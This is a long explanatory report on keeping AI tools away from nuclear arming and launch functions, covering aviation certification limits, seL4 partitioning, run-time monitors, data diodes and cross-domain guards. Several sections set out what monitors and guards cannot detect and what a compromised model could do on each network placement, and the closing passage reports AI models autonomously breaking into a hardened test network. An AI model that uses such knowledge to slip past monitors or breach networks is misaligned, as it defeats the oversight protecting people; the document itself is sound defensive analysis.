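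Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. The original design worked only at high speed, could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and needed a second signal, a high g-force, to activate. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. MCAS could also activate again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it, so the total movement could be much larger. The hazard rating did not rise. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA test pilots knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. In 2019, an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it gave the FAA.

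In October 2018, an angle-of-attack vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both crews had to work out what was happening while the control column shook and their instruments showed conflicting readings.

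Crews could make the assumed response, but not reliably enough for it to be a good basis for a safety rating. Indonesian investigators found that on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely, with the help of an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from both vanes, acts once per event and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. Congress changed the certification law in 2020, so the FAA's guidance now asks manufacturers to clearly document important failures and how long pilots take to respond to them.

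### Which levels admit learned components

Civil regulators have so far kept learned components out of the two highest levels. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, said it would initially accept supervised learning, in which a model trains on labeled examples, only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D or below. EASA says it set these limits because experience is still scarce and methods for meeting the hardest objectives are not ready. It also bars designers from lowering the level of individual parts inside a learned component, so they cannot avoid the limits by dividing up a network and its supporting software.

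EASA also sorts AI by authority. At Level 1, the AI assists, and a human decides and acts. At Level 2, the AI may choose and carry out actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it has full authority. Advisory AI belongs at Level 1, but the criticality ceiling still applies to it because advice can be dangerous. Aviation already grades cockpit displays by the harm that misleading data could cause.

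EASA is turning these limits into formal rules, and published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI, which includes chatbots, for later. EASA told the training magazine Halldale that the proposal limits criticality at first and does not permit learning during operation (*Navigating the Runway*). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet issued its responses in September (Ryan 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA published a draft of its next concept paper, which extends to Level 3 systems and to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

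Industry is writing a matching standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the FAA, describes the draft. The first issue covers only models that train offline on labeled data, and designers cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for anything above level C. Air traffic software has its own grades, and the draft would allow one more of them than EASA's concept paper does. The first issue leaves out human factors and information security, although both matter a great deal for advisory software. The drafters had hoped to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives December 31 as the target.

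Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, report that the group has not agreed on how to approve a learned component at level A or B. They also describe a dispute over method. The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model, and wants more evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and how much a slight change in an input changes its output.

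The FAA has approved a way to certify one small network. Collins built it to recommend the most efficient cruising altitude, which previously took much more computation. Because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion at little risk, the function is only level D. Even so, Collins had to document the training data, the training process and the conditions in which the network would operate.

In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in cars that supplements ISO 26262. Developers who follow it argue, with evidence about data, training and testing, that a learned component is safe enough for its task. The specification sets no general maximum ASIL for learned components, so in principle one could carry an ASIL D requirement. The safety argument for that would be very hard to make in practice, which is why decomposition is attractive.

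### What carries over to nuclear functions

Arming or launching a nuclear weapon by mistake would rate as catastrophic on any civil scale. Aviation regulators do not yet accept learned components even where a failure would be hazardous, the next level down. Aviation has far more operating data than any weapon programme and a strong commercial reason to approve AI, yet its experts have no agreed method for approving it at either level. This supports keeping learned components out of surety-critical functions.

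The failure rates carry over much less well. Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident record. Airliners once suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total among them:

(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

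Airlines now fly tens of millions of hours a year, so they would soon find out if the calculations were badly wrong.

Launch decisions have no such record. No president has ordered a nuclear strike because of a missile warning, and serious false alarms have been few. Even if there had been ten comparable alarms and none had led to a launch, that record would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of up to 26 per cent that the next one would. The actual alarms also happened with different equipment and under different leaders, so even this weak estimate overstates what the data can support. Any failure rate per crisis offered for an advisory AI is therefore a guess.

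The car industry's formula would be misleading here. Nuclear crises are very rare, so a program that helps officers judge missile warnings might receive the lowest exposure rating. Even with the worst severity and controllability, the total would be 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, or ASIL A, the lowest ASIL grade. A warning system is built for those rare crises, so their rarity should not lower its grade as it reasonably does for a car fault that matters only on icy mountain roads. The severity scales also stop too low. The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple fatalities", so its top class would include both a small air crash and a nuclear war.

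The civil rules on independence are more useful. Dual phenomenology in missile warning is a form of two-channel checking and has the same weakness as the car with one camera. If a single learned program combined the infrared and radar data before anybody saw them, analysts would no longer have two independent reports, and one error in the program could make both sensors appear to agree. Keeping a separate, conventionally processed display for each sensor would preserve the check.

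MCAS suggests two further rules for nuclear systems. Designers should not lower a tool's criticality on the assumption that an officer will catch its mistakes, unless they have tested officers under realistic conditions, with other alarms sounding. They should also reassess the tool's criticality whenever it gains a new task or loses a safeguard.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposes a test that does not need a failure rate. If people fully and independently verify an AI tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. If they rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk. The test would suit nuclear planning and warning better than any of the numerical scales, although a president with a few minutes to decide could independently verify little of the output.

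## Partitions and run-time monitors inside a computer

Space and power are limited in an aircraft or a missile, so designers may want to run an AI tool on the same computer as software that handles critical signals. Partitioning both memory and processing time can keep the two apart. Partitions are not enough if the tool's output directly drives something, such as a flight control. In that case, engineers add a run-time monitor, a simple, verified component that watches the tool and overrides it when it leaves safe limits.

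### One machine that behaves like several

Around 1980, designers of secure military computers tried to enforce a single security policy over a whole machine, and then had to grant exceptions to ordinary services such as the print queue. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) proposed starting from an arrangement that is easier to reason about, in which each program has its own computer and wires connect only the computers that need to communicate. Where separate computers would cost too much, a small piece of software called a separation kernel recreates this arrangement on one processor. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and has full control of the hardware. Rushby's kernel succeeds if the environment it gives each program is indistinguishable from a separate computer.

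That test has a mathematical form. Suppose a red program and a black program share a machine. Let R(s) and B(s) be the parts of the machine's complete state s that each program can observe. When the machine carries out an operation for the red program, its state changes from s to s′, and two things must hold:

R(s′) = the state that red would have reached on a private machine

B(s′) = B(s)

The first condition requires that red gets the right result, and the second requires that nothing changes for black. Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

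Most programs need to exchange some data, so Rushby added a way to prove that they have no channel other than the intended one. If two programs communicate through a shared area of memory, the verifier gives each program its own copy, which cuts the connection, and then tries to prove that the programs are isolated. If the proof succeeds, the shared area was the only channel between them.

A British government laboratory built an early kernel of this kind that took up only about 5,000 words of memory. The kernel did no scheduling. Each program ran until it gave up the processor, so one faulty program could stop all the others. Rushby classed this as a reliability problem rather than a security problem. In a nuclear weapon system it could be a safety problem, because one of the stopped programs might be the one that sends a safing command.

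### Memory, time and shared devices

ARINC 653, the aviation industry's standard for partitioned operating systems, covers time as well as memory. For software that cancels critical signals or sends safing commands, the Department of the Air Force requires any real-time operating system to provide ARINC 653 partitions or an equivalent. According to *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023), a program must not contaminate another partition's code, data or input and output, or use more than its share of a common resource. A failure in hardware that only one partition uses must not affect the others.

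Separation in memory means no program can access memory that belongs to another partition. The processor's memory management unit, a circuit that checks every address a program uses, enforces this. Each partition has its own table of permitted addresses, and the operating system loads the right table whenever it switches partitions. If an AI tool tries to write outside its table, the hardware blocks the write and signals the operating system, which can restart the tool. The Air Force manual also requires the hardware to keep program code read-only and to prevent data from being run as code, which makes it harder for an intruder to insert new instructions.

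Separation in time means that no program can delay another by more than an agreed amount. An ARINC 653 system follows a fixed, repeating schedule. In every 100 milliseconds, for example, a safing program might have the first 20, an AI tool the next 60, and other software the last 20. A hardware timer ends the AI tool's turn even if the tool is stuck in an endless loop. The drawbacks are that time the safing program does not need may go to waste, and a command that arrives just after the safing program's turn ends must wait 80 milliseconds.

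Shared devices are harder to separate. Many, including network cards, use direct memory access to copy data into memory without going through the processor. This bypasses the memory management unit, so a program that controls such a device could use it to overwrite another partition. The early British kernel banned direct memory access. Many newer computers have a second checking circuit, the IOMMU, that limits which addresses a device can reach. The operating system can also give each device to one partition, which then handles requests from the rest. Direct memory access matters for AI because neural networks often run on graphics processors, which depend heavily on it.

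### What the seL4 proofs cover

Ordinary testing can find holes in a partition but cannot show that none remain. In July 2009, researchers in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that the code of a small kernel called seL4 does exactly what its formal specification requires. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, far too many for this method.

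A later proof shows that the compiled program matches the source code on supported processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Others show that seL4 can stop a program from changing data, learning information or blocking another program's access to resources without authorization. The verification company Proofcraft completed these security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

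All of this assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as its makers describe, and that any device with direct memory access uses that access properly, among other conditions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The IOMMU would normally enforce proper memory access by devices, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel takes the IOMMU into account.

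Defects have been found in code that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed one that had let a program crash the kernel on certain x86 machines in every version since 4.0.0. That configuration had not been verified. A later release fixed more problems in unproved code, several of which the AI company Anthropic had reported. This record is good evidence for the value of the proofs, but it also means that a weapon programme would need one of the verified configurations rather than just any build of seL4.

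There is also a gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has yet proved that the formal specification provides everything a developer would expect from the reference manual. The hardest cases involve one program waiting for another.

The original proofs did not cover limits on processor time. A newer version of seL4 can impose them, for instance by limiting a network driver to 2 microseconds in every 10. Proofcraft has now proved that version's code correct on RISC-V, an open processor design, and is adapting the proof for Arm. To guarantee a deadline, engineers also need to know the longest time the kernel can take. Heiser's group has worked this out for some RISC-V processors, but its older analysis for Arm went out of date after Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction takes.

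For nuclear software, the Air Force relies on the operating system's track record. The system must have been on sale for at least five years, and its maker must have changed the core of the scheduler less than twice a year on average. Heiser, whose group created seL4 and has an interest in it, notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three established commercial partitioned systems. A long record in aircraft is reassuring about random faults, but it is weaker evidence that a system can resist an attacker who looks for a fault that normal use never triggers.

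Neither a proof of the kernel nor its track record shows that a program running on it produces correct output. If designers allow an AI tool to send missile warnings to a display, even a perfect kernel will deliver a false warning unchanged.

### Extra cores and shared caches

The seL4 proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single core, the part of a processor that carries out instructions. Most new processors run several cores at once. The US Air Force's *Multicore Processor Environments Supporting Safety Critical Functions* (2022), an advisory to aircraft programmes, says single-core chips are becoming hard to get.

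Cores share the route to main memory, so a program on one core can slow a program on another without touching its data. In an invented example, a safing program needs 1 millisecond of calculation and makes 20,000 memory requests of 50 nanoseconds each, so it finishes in 2 milliseconds. If an AI tool on the next core floods the memory system and delays each of those requests by another 100 nanoseconds, the safing program takes 4 milliseconds. It would miss a 3-millisecond deadline even though both programs stayed within their assigned memory and time slots.

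The advisory's draft standards call for engineers to find every such interference channel and test the worst combinations. Each core must have its own lowest-level cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, and designers must divide any larger caches between cores. They must also switch off unused cores and power-saving features, and prevent safety-related programs from moving between cores while running. These measures are sensible, but they depend on engineers finding all the channels in a chip whose maker may not publish its full design.

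Even on one core, according to Sison, one program can leak a secret to another by changing what is in the cache, which changes how long the second program takes to read its own memory. The memory management unit can't block this, because neither program accesses the other's memory. To close the channel, the kernel must either divide the cache between programs or empty it at each switch and then wait until a fixed time has passed, so that the time taken to empty it reveals nothing. Common x86 and Arm processors lacked some of the instructions this needs. An experimental RISC-V processor has them, and Sison's group is still working on a proof that seL4 closes these channels on suitable hardware.

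For a surety-critical function, a delayed safing command is probably a greater worry than a leak. Leaks still matter, because a program could use the cache to read an authorization code it should never have. The Air Force manual limits the time in which this could happen by requiring software to overwrite authorization codes and prearm signals as soon as it has sent them.

Some attacks exploit the hardware. In Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another partition. The manual requires memory hardware that corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit errors. This helps, but an attack that flips more than two bits at once can get past it.

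Researchers are trying to extend the seL4 proofs to several cores, mainly by running a separate copy of the kernel on each. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes a prototype that runs the kernel on one core, which manages the programs on the others. Until this work is complete, a separate processor with its own memory is the more convincing way to keep an AI tool away from arming or launch software. It is close to Rushby's original boxes and removes most of the shared parts engineers would otherwise have to analyse.

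### How a run-time monitor takes over

A learned component that steers an aircraft has to influence the controls, so no partition can make it harmless. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex for complex controllers that nobody could fully verify. The standards body ASTM International adopted a similar approach, now called run-time assurance, in its standard F3269, first published in 2017 for drones. It works as follows:

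1. The learned controller reads its sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses trusted measurements to calculate whether the aircraft could still recover after following that command.
3. If it could, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it could not, the monitor switches control to a backup, a simple program that engineers have verified by conventional means.
5. The monitor may return control once the aircraft is well inside its limits, with enough margin to stop control from flicking back and forth.

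Timing is the difficult part, because the monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose a drone must stay above a floor of 150 metres. It is descending at speed *v*, the switch to the backup takes time *t*, and the backup can slow the descent at rate *a*. The monitor must then take over at or above this height:

floor + *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 50 metres per second, with a one-second switch to the backup and a deceleration of 20 metres per second squared, the drone loses 50 metres before the backup acts and another 62.5 while it pulls up. The monitor must therefore step in at about 263 metres. A real formula would also allow for the learned controller steepening the dive during that second. The calculation does not depend on how the neural network makes decisions, so engineers can show that the floor holds without understanding the network.

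Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace demonstrated the method in 2020 on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. In a design based on F3269, a neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, and several different monitors checked whether it was safe to continue. The system stayed safe even when the network was defective. This was a favourable case, because the edge of a runway is a clear limit and an aircraft on the ground can stop.

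The F-16 fighter has a similar safeguard in service, though it monitors a human pilot instead of a learned controller. Its automatic ground-collision system continually predicts whether a last-moment pull-up would still clear the terrain, and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot waits too long. Declassified footage from 2016 shows the system rescuing a trainee who had passed out in a hard turn. It began the recovery at roughly 9,000 feet, when the aircraft was diving steeply at more than 600 knots, and levelled it out above 4,000 feet.

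Military regulators have been cautious about relying on such monitors for learned software. The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), a short airworthiness advisory, warns that neural networks and similar software typically do not meet some of the usual criteria for safety-critical aircraft software. It says programme offices may need special architectures and tailored criteria, and should consult the Air Force's specialists early. The advisory does not specify run-time assurance or any other architecture, but Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) refers to safety monitors, built by traditional methods, that keep the whole system's behaviour within limits. The Authority expects software that keeps adapting in service to be much harder to certify.

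Partitions and monitors work best together, because a monitor is useless if the program it watches can overwrite it. Green Hills Software (2025), which sells a partitioned operating system, recommends both as short-term measures for AI in aircraft.

### Writing a check that is simpler than the task

Run-time assurance works only when someone can write a check that is simpler than the task. For example, flying a drone well may take a large neural network, but checking that it stays above 150 metres takes only a height, a descent rate and a line of arithmetic. An altimeter measures the height directly, so the monitor does not have to rely on the network's estimates of the drone's surroundings.

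The question "Is this attack real?" does not meet the condition. A monitor that could distinguish false warnings from real ones would be doing the warning system's job, and would be at least as hard to verify. Engineers could train a second network to check the first, but they would then need to prove the second one reliable. Simple checks can still reject absurd outputs, such as a missile track that breaks the laws of physics, but they would not catch a realistic simulation fed into the live system by mistake.

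Most of the proposed nuclear uses of AI fall somewhere between these two cases.

| Learned component's task | Possible simple check | How much the check settles |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an aircraft above a minimum height | Compare height and descent rate with the room needed to recover | Nearly everything, if the sensors and backup work |
| Choose a route for a message | Confirm that the message arrived intact and on time, or else send it by every route | Most of it, though waiting for confirmation uses up time |
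| Match weapons to targets | Check range, stock and prohibited locations | Only part, since a plan can obey every rule and still be a bad one |
| Judge whether an attack is real | Check that tracks are physically possible and that sensors agree | Little, because plausible false data can pass |

Rushby's 1981 paper contains an early example of a partial check. An encryption device had to send some message headers unencrypted, and the software that prepared them was too complex to verify. Rushby placed a simple "censor" in the path to reject anything that did not look like a legitimate header. The censor could not detect whether a well-formed header concealed a secret, but it could reduce how much leaked. Similarly, a monitor on a strike-planning tool could check the form of a plan and a few fixed limits, but not the judgment behind it.

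### When the fallback is to do nothing

A monitor also needs a safe fallback. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup must keep it flying. For arming and launching, the obvious fallback is to do nothing, and the Air Force manual requires this. When nuclear software detects an unrecoverable fault that could affect a critical signal, it must return to a safe state and stop all critical signals. Each nuclear-critical processor must also have a watchdog, a hardware timer that helps detect software failures and can trigger a shutdown. The manual does not treat the speed of critical signals as a safety concern, except for safing commands.

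A system that does nothing satisfies the "never" half of the always/never requirement but can breach the "always" half. Suppose a monitor checks a launch system ten times a second and wrongly detects a fault once in a million checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false shutdown in that hour is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.5 per cent. The errors may not be independent across a missile force, because identical software could shut down every missile at once. An enemy who learned what triggers the monitor could try to cause such a shutdown.

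Designers can reduce false shutdowns by requiring two monitors to agree before either can act. But if each monitor misses one real danger in 1,000, and their misses are independent, the pair will miss about two in 1,000, because a miss by either one prevents the shutdown.

An advisory tool seems to have an easier fallback, since the monitor can withdraw the tool's output and leave officers with their ordinary displays. That works only if those displays still function and the officers still practise using them. Officers may also mistake a warning screen that has gone blank after a fault for one with no warnings to show, so the tool should show plainly that it has stopped working.

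## Air gaps, data diodes and guards between networks

An AI tool on a separate computer can still affect arming or launch software if a network connects the two computers. Engineers control what passes between networks in three main ways. With an air gap, no cable or radio link connects the protected network to any other. A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A cross-domain guard can allow traffic both ways, but it inspects the content and blocks whatever breaks its rules.

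### What an air gap leaves open

*Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) defines an air gap as physical separation from any network, which forces an attacker to gain physical access to the system. This is a serious obstacle, because someone who could otherwise try thousands of times from another continent has to get a person or an object into a guarded building.

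Most isolated systems still need staff to install updates, replace broken parts and take records away for analysis, and each visit briefly bridges the air gap. Intruders have reached isolated military and industrial networks through removable media, suppliers and maintenance work. Avin and Amadae note that a hostile state might even try to become a parts supplier for its adversary's military systems. The Department of the Air Force's nuclear software manual has separate rules for physical media and for write-once media, which nobody can alter after recording.

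Learned components make an air gap harder to maintain. According to Avin and Amadae, complex autonomous software usually needs many inputs, some from networks, while good security practice limits inputs. A missile-warning model, for example, needs live sensor data. Staff could carry new versions of a model across the gap by hand, but the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. A digital signature can confirm that the file is the one the supplier approved, but it can't rule out tampering before the supplier signed it. An air gap therefore suits a maintenance predictor updated once a year much better than a model that depends on fresh intelligence.

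### How a data diode works

In most data diodes, a laser or light-emitting diode on the sending side turns data into pulses of light, which travel down a glass fibre to a detector on the receiving side. The sending side has no detector and the receiving side has no light source, so no data can come back along the fibre, whatever software either computer is running.

A firewall can also enforce a one-way rule, but the rule depends on settings that an administrator can get wrong or an intruder can change. Engineers call this logical separation, as opposed to the physical separation of a diode or an air gap.

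The direction of a diode should depend on what needs protecting. Intelligence agencies often point diodes inward, which lets reports enter a secret network and stops secrets from leaving, but does not keep harmful data out. For a surety-critical system, interference is usually a greater danger than leakage, so the diode should point outward. The Air Force already bars nuclear-critical software from processing anything that frequently updated software sends back to it, and an outward diode would enforce this rule in hardware. However, it would also let copies of possibly classified data leave the protected network, so the receiving network also needs strong protection.

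The missing return path also causes practical problems, because on an ordinary network the receiver acknowledges what arrives and the sender repeats anything that went missing. TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic, cannot open a connection without a reply. Engineers therefore put a small computer at each end of the diode. The sending computer acknowledges the data locally and transmits it across the diode without waiting for an answer. The receiving computer checks what arrives and passes it on over a new connection.

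Some data will still get lost. Suppose the link loses one packet in 100,000 at random, and a file takes up 10,000 packets. The chance that the file loses at least one packet is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. If the sender transmits everything twice, the file is incomplete only when both copies of a packet are lost, which would happen to about one file in a million. Sending twice halves the link's capacity, and the one-in-a-million figure holds only if losses are independent. A receiver that restarts and misses a second of data could lose both copies, so the sender should space them out.

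The receiving side of a data diode can't send requests back through it. An AI tool behind an outward diode gets only the data that somebody decided in advance to send, so an analyst who wants last Tuesday's temperature readings can't request them through the diode. When no data arrives, it could mean that nothing has happened or that the sender has failed. A regular "still working" message from the sender solves that problem, but the sender has no automatic way to learn that the receiver has broken down, so somebody has to report it by telephone.

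### How a guard rebuilds a message

The US government calls guards and related equipment "cross-domain solutions". *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), describes a cross-domain solution as a controlled interface between security domains. A security domain is a system with a single security level and a single authority in charge of it. One type, an access solution, lets someone on a more secret network use a computer on a less secret one. Keystrokes and mouse movements go to the other computer and a picture of its screen comes back, but no files cross. Another type, a transfer solution, moves the data itself and filters it on the way. People usually mean this type when they refer to a guard.

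The categories overlap in practice. Bachicha, who leads work on transfer solutions at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, counts among them systems that use one-way diodes and others that rely on hand-carried media.

A guard is much more restrictive than a firewall. Adam explains that a firewall connects networks at the same security level, while a guard connects networks at different levels and allows only a few services, such as messages and file transfers. It does not forward internet packets at all. A typical guard handles a message in five steps:

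1. It ends the sender's connection, so the original packets go no further.
2. It extracts the values from the message.
3. It compares each value with a written rule for that field.
4. It writes a new message that contains only the approved values.
5. It opens a separate connection to the protected network and sends the new message.

*Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, a page from Owl Cyber Defense, which sells the equipment, describes the break between the first and last steps as ending the protocol on one side and resuming it on the other. It also recommends building each filter independently, so that one programming mistake does not defeat them all. Rebuilding the message removes anything hidden in parts the rules do not mention, such as extra data an attacker adds after the last field, because the guard has nowhere to copy it.

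These checks apply to the form of a message. Suppose an AI tool sends reports of possible missile tracks to a protected network, each with four fields. The rules below are invented but typical of what a guard can enforce.

| Field | Guard's rule | False report that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Must be on a list of 12 approved names | The name of a real sensor that detected nothing |
| Time | Must be within the last 60 seconds | The current time, for an event that never happened |
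| Position | Must be a valid latitude and longitude | Any point on Earth |
| Confidence | Must be a whole number from 0 to 100 | 97, for sunlight reflected off a cloud |

A stricter guard could reject messages that report impossible speeds or positions that no sensor covers. Like a run-time monitor, however, it could not check whether the reported missile exists.

A guard gives much stronger protection when every message it allows would be tolerable. General Neuman's proposal to let AI choose routes for messages to the forces could meet this condition. If officers approve eight routes in advance and the guard accepts only a number from 1 to 8, the worst a corrupted model can do is pick the slowest or least reliable route every time. A guard gives the least protection when it has to pass free text. It can shorten a language model's summary of the intelligence and strip out its formatting,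 but it cannot detect a misleading sentence.

Guards are also expensive and need regular upkeep. Adam estimates that a new design takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. It must pass laboratory tests overseen by the National Security Agency, and the Pentagon requires routine patches and yearly re-accreditation after installation. One reason Adam gives for using a guard despite this is that it may be safer than having staff carry files between networks on removable media. Adam also calls guards high-value targets and lists suppliers, malicious insiders and access to the building among the threats. A guard has far more that can go wrong than a diode does. It has to read hostile messages to reject them, so a mistake in its software could let an attacker through.

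### Isolation in US nuclear networks

The best-known American example of isolation is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which carries emergency action messages from Strategic Command to missile and bomber forces. Airforce Technology's *SACCS system* dates its introduction to 1963 and counts 93 active nodes across the country. Insinna's *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* reports that the Air Force used 8-inch floppy disks in SACCS until June 2019, when it replaced them with solid-state storage. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron responsible for SACCS, saw its age as an advantage: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address" (The Washington Times, 2019).

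Rossi's claim is too strong. Attacks over the internet can't reach a system without an Internet Protocol address, and few intruders have 1970s computers to practise on. But SACCS still has suppliers, maintenance staff and dozens of sites to guard, so it is open to the same routes of attack as other air-gapped systems.

The Air Force is replacing the system anyway, because parts have worn out and nobody makes new ones. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a summary of the Air Force's 2026 budget request, describes a move from time-division multiplexing to Internet Protocol. Time-division multiplexing gives each user of a line a reserved slot that recurs many times a second, even when the user has nothing to send. With Internet Protocol, computers split data into addressed packets, which routers forward over lines that many users can share.

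A system can use Internet Protocol without being on the public internet, as the US military's large closed networks do. However, the replacement will connect through networks belonging to the Air Force and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs communications for the whole Defense Department, so its separation from other traffic will probably depend more on encryption and router settings and less on its own equipment.

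The change may still improve security overall. An earlier plan would have replaced SACCS components with a Navy message system, and the U.S. Air Force expected the new equipment to reduce cybersecurity problems. The current plan includes a centre to watch the network for intrusions. An old system that nobody can repair also threatens the "always" requirement, though SACCS is not the only way to deliver an order. HigherGov describes it as the main "non-survivable" system, meaning planners do not expect it to survive a nuclear attack.

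The new Sentinel missile will bring further changes in the early 2030s. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Delivering deterrence* describes a full replacement of the land-based missiles, launch systems and command infrastructure, with an architecture that is easier to adapt. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) reports that the programme includes hardened underground links. The Air Force also plans to integrate the SACCS replacement with Sentinel, so engineers will have to examine the security of both together.

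Officials have several worries about this shift. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon has discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems and wants to use commercial systems in future NC3. Some members of Congress doubt that NC3 could keep operating under a cyberattack. Congress now requires a yearly assessment of NC3's cyber resilience, and in the fiscal 2022 defence law it ordered an independent review of cyber and other risks that could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent nuclear use. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026) announced in January an examination of whether the department is effectively reducing the risks to its high-risk NC3 systems. These concerns and reviews are not evidence that anyone has broken into NC3.

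Avin and Amadae warn that satellite and logistics systems that also serve conventional forces often get less security scrutiny because people do not think of them as nuclear. AI could make this worse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that AI interacts across nuclear systems instead of operating as a discrete piece of hardware, and calls for safety reviews that account for this. This matters for network design because engineers can draw a boundary around a radio or a computer much more easily than around an AI service that reads from a dozen networks and answers users on all of them.

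### Three places for an advisory model

An advisory model could receive data from the critical network through a diode that only lets data out, send data into that network through a guard, or run on the network itself.

| Placement | What the AI can alter | What a compromised model could do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads through an outward diode | Its own network and the display that people read | Mislead its readers, or leak the data it receives | The judgment of those readers and the secrecy of the copied data |
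| Feeds in through a guard | The few fields that the guard accepts | Send the most harmful message the rules allow, stop sending, or exploit a flaw in the guard | The guard's software and every program that uses the accepted values |
| Runs on the critical network | Anything that its permissions and the network's settings allow | Change shared data, overload the network or try to break into other machines | Every machine it can reach |

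The outward diode is the best choice for most AI advice. For example, the planned AI interface to the Minuteman III's maintenance data would draw on about 60 existing systems. If engineers joined these systems to one network, an intruder in any of them might reach the rest. If each system instead had its own outward diode to the AI's network, the AI could combine their data while the systems stayed separate from one another. Its advice could get back to them only through a technician who read it and acted on it.

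Bad data can still reach the model through a diode in the permitted direction. Avin and Amadae describe adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker crafts to make a trained model reliably give the wrong answer. An enemy who could influence what a sensor detects might therefore mislead a model without entering a network. This weakness exists in all three placements, but when the model is behind an outward diode, its errors can reach only people.

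Some tasks need an answer inside the critical network faster than a person can type it in. Message routing may be one of them, and a guard would then be reasonable if the list of permitted answers is short. The model would also need data on which links are working, and that data would have to flow out of the critical network. An outward diode and an inward guard together make a two-way connection, so protection against interference would depend entirely on the guard. Even with the guard, the model would still fall under the Air Force's software manual, which also covers software that only interfaces with nuclear weapon software.

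A model running on the critical network could query any data it needed without copies leaving the network, and it could keep working if a war cut outside links. But its separation from surety-critical software would then depend on permissions, network settings and the partitions inside each computer. Control of the network should still not be enough to launch a missile, because the weapon system should lack the information needed to generate an order. However, it might be enough to delay an order, block a cancellation or falsify the status information that crews see.

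### AI attackers and logical separation

Recent progress in AI hacking strengthens the case for physical separation. On December 1, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. The institute, a British government body, had built the network with strong security and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

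Each run began on a computer with access to the network but no login credentials for it. The model had to gain administrative control of the research section, which the designers had separated from the corporate and management sections. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that the models ran experiments and built some of their own tools.

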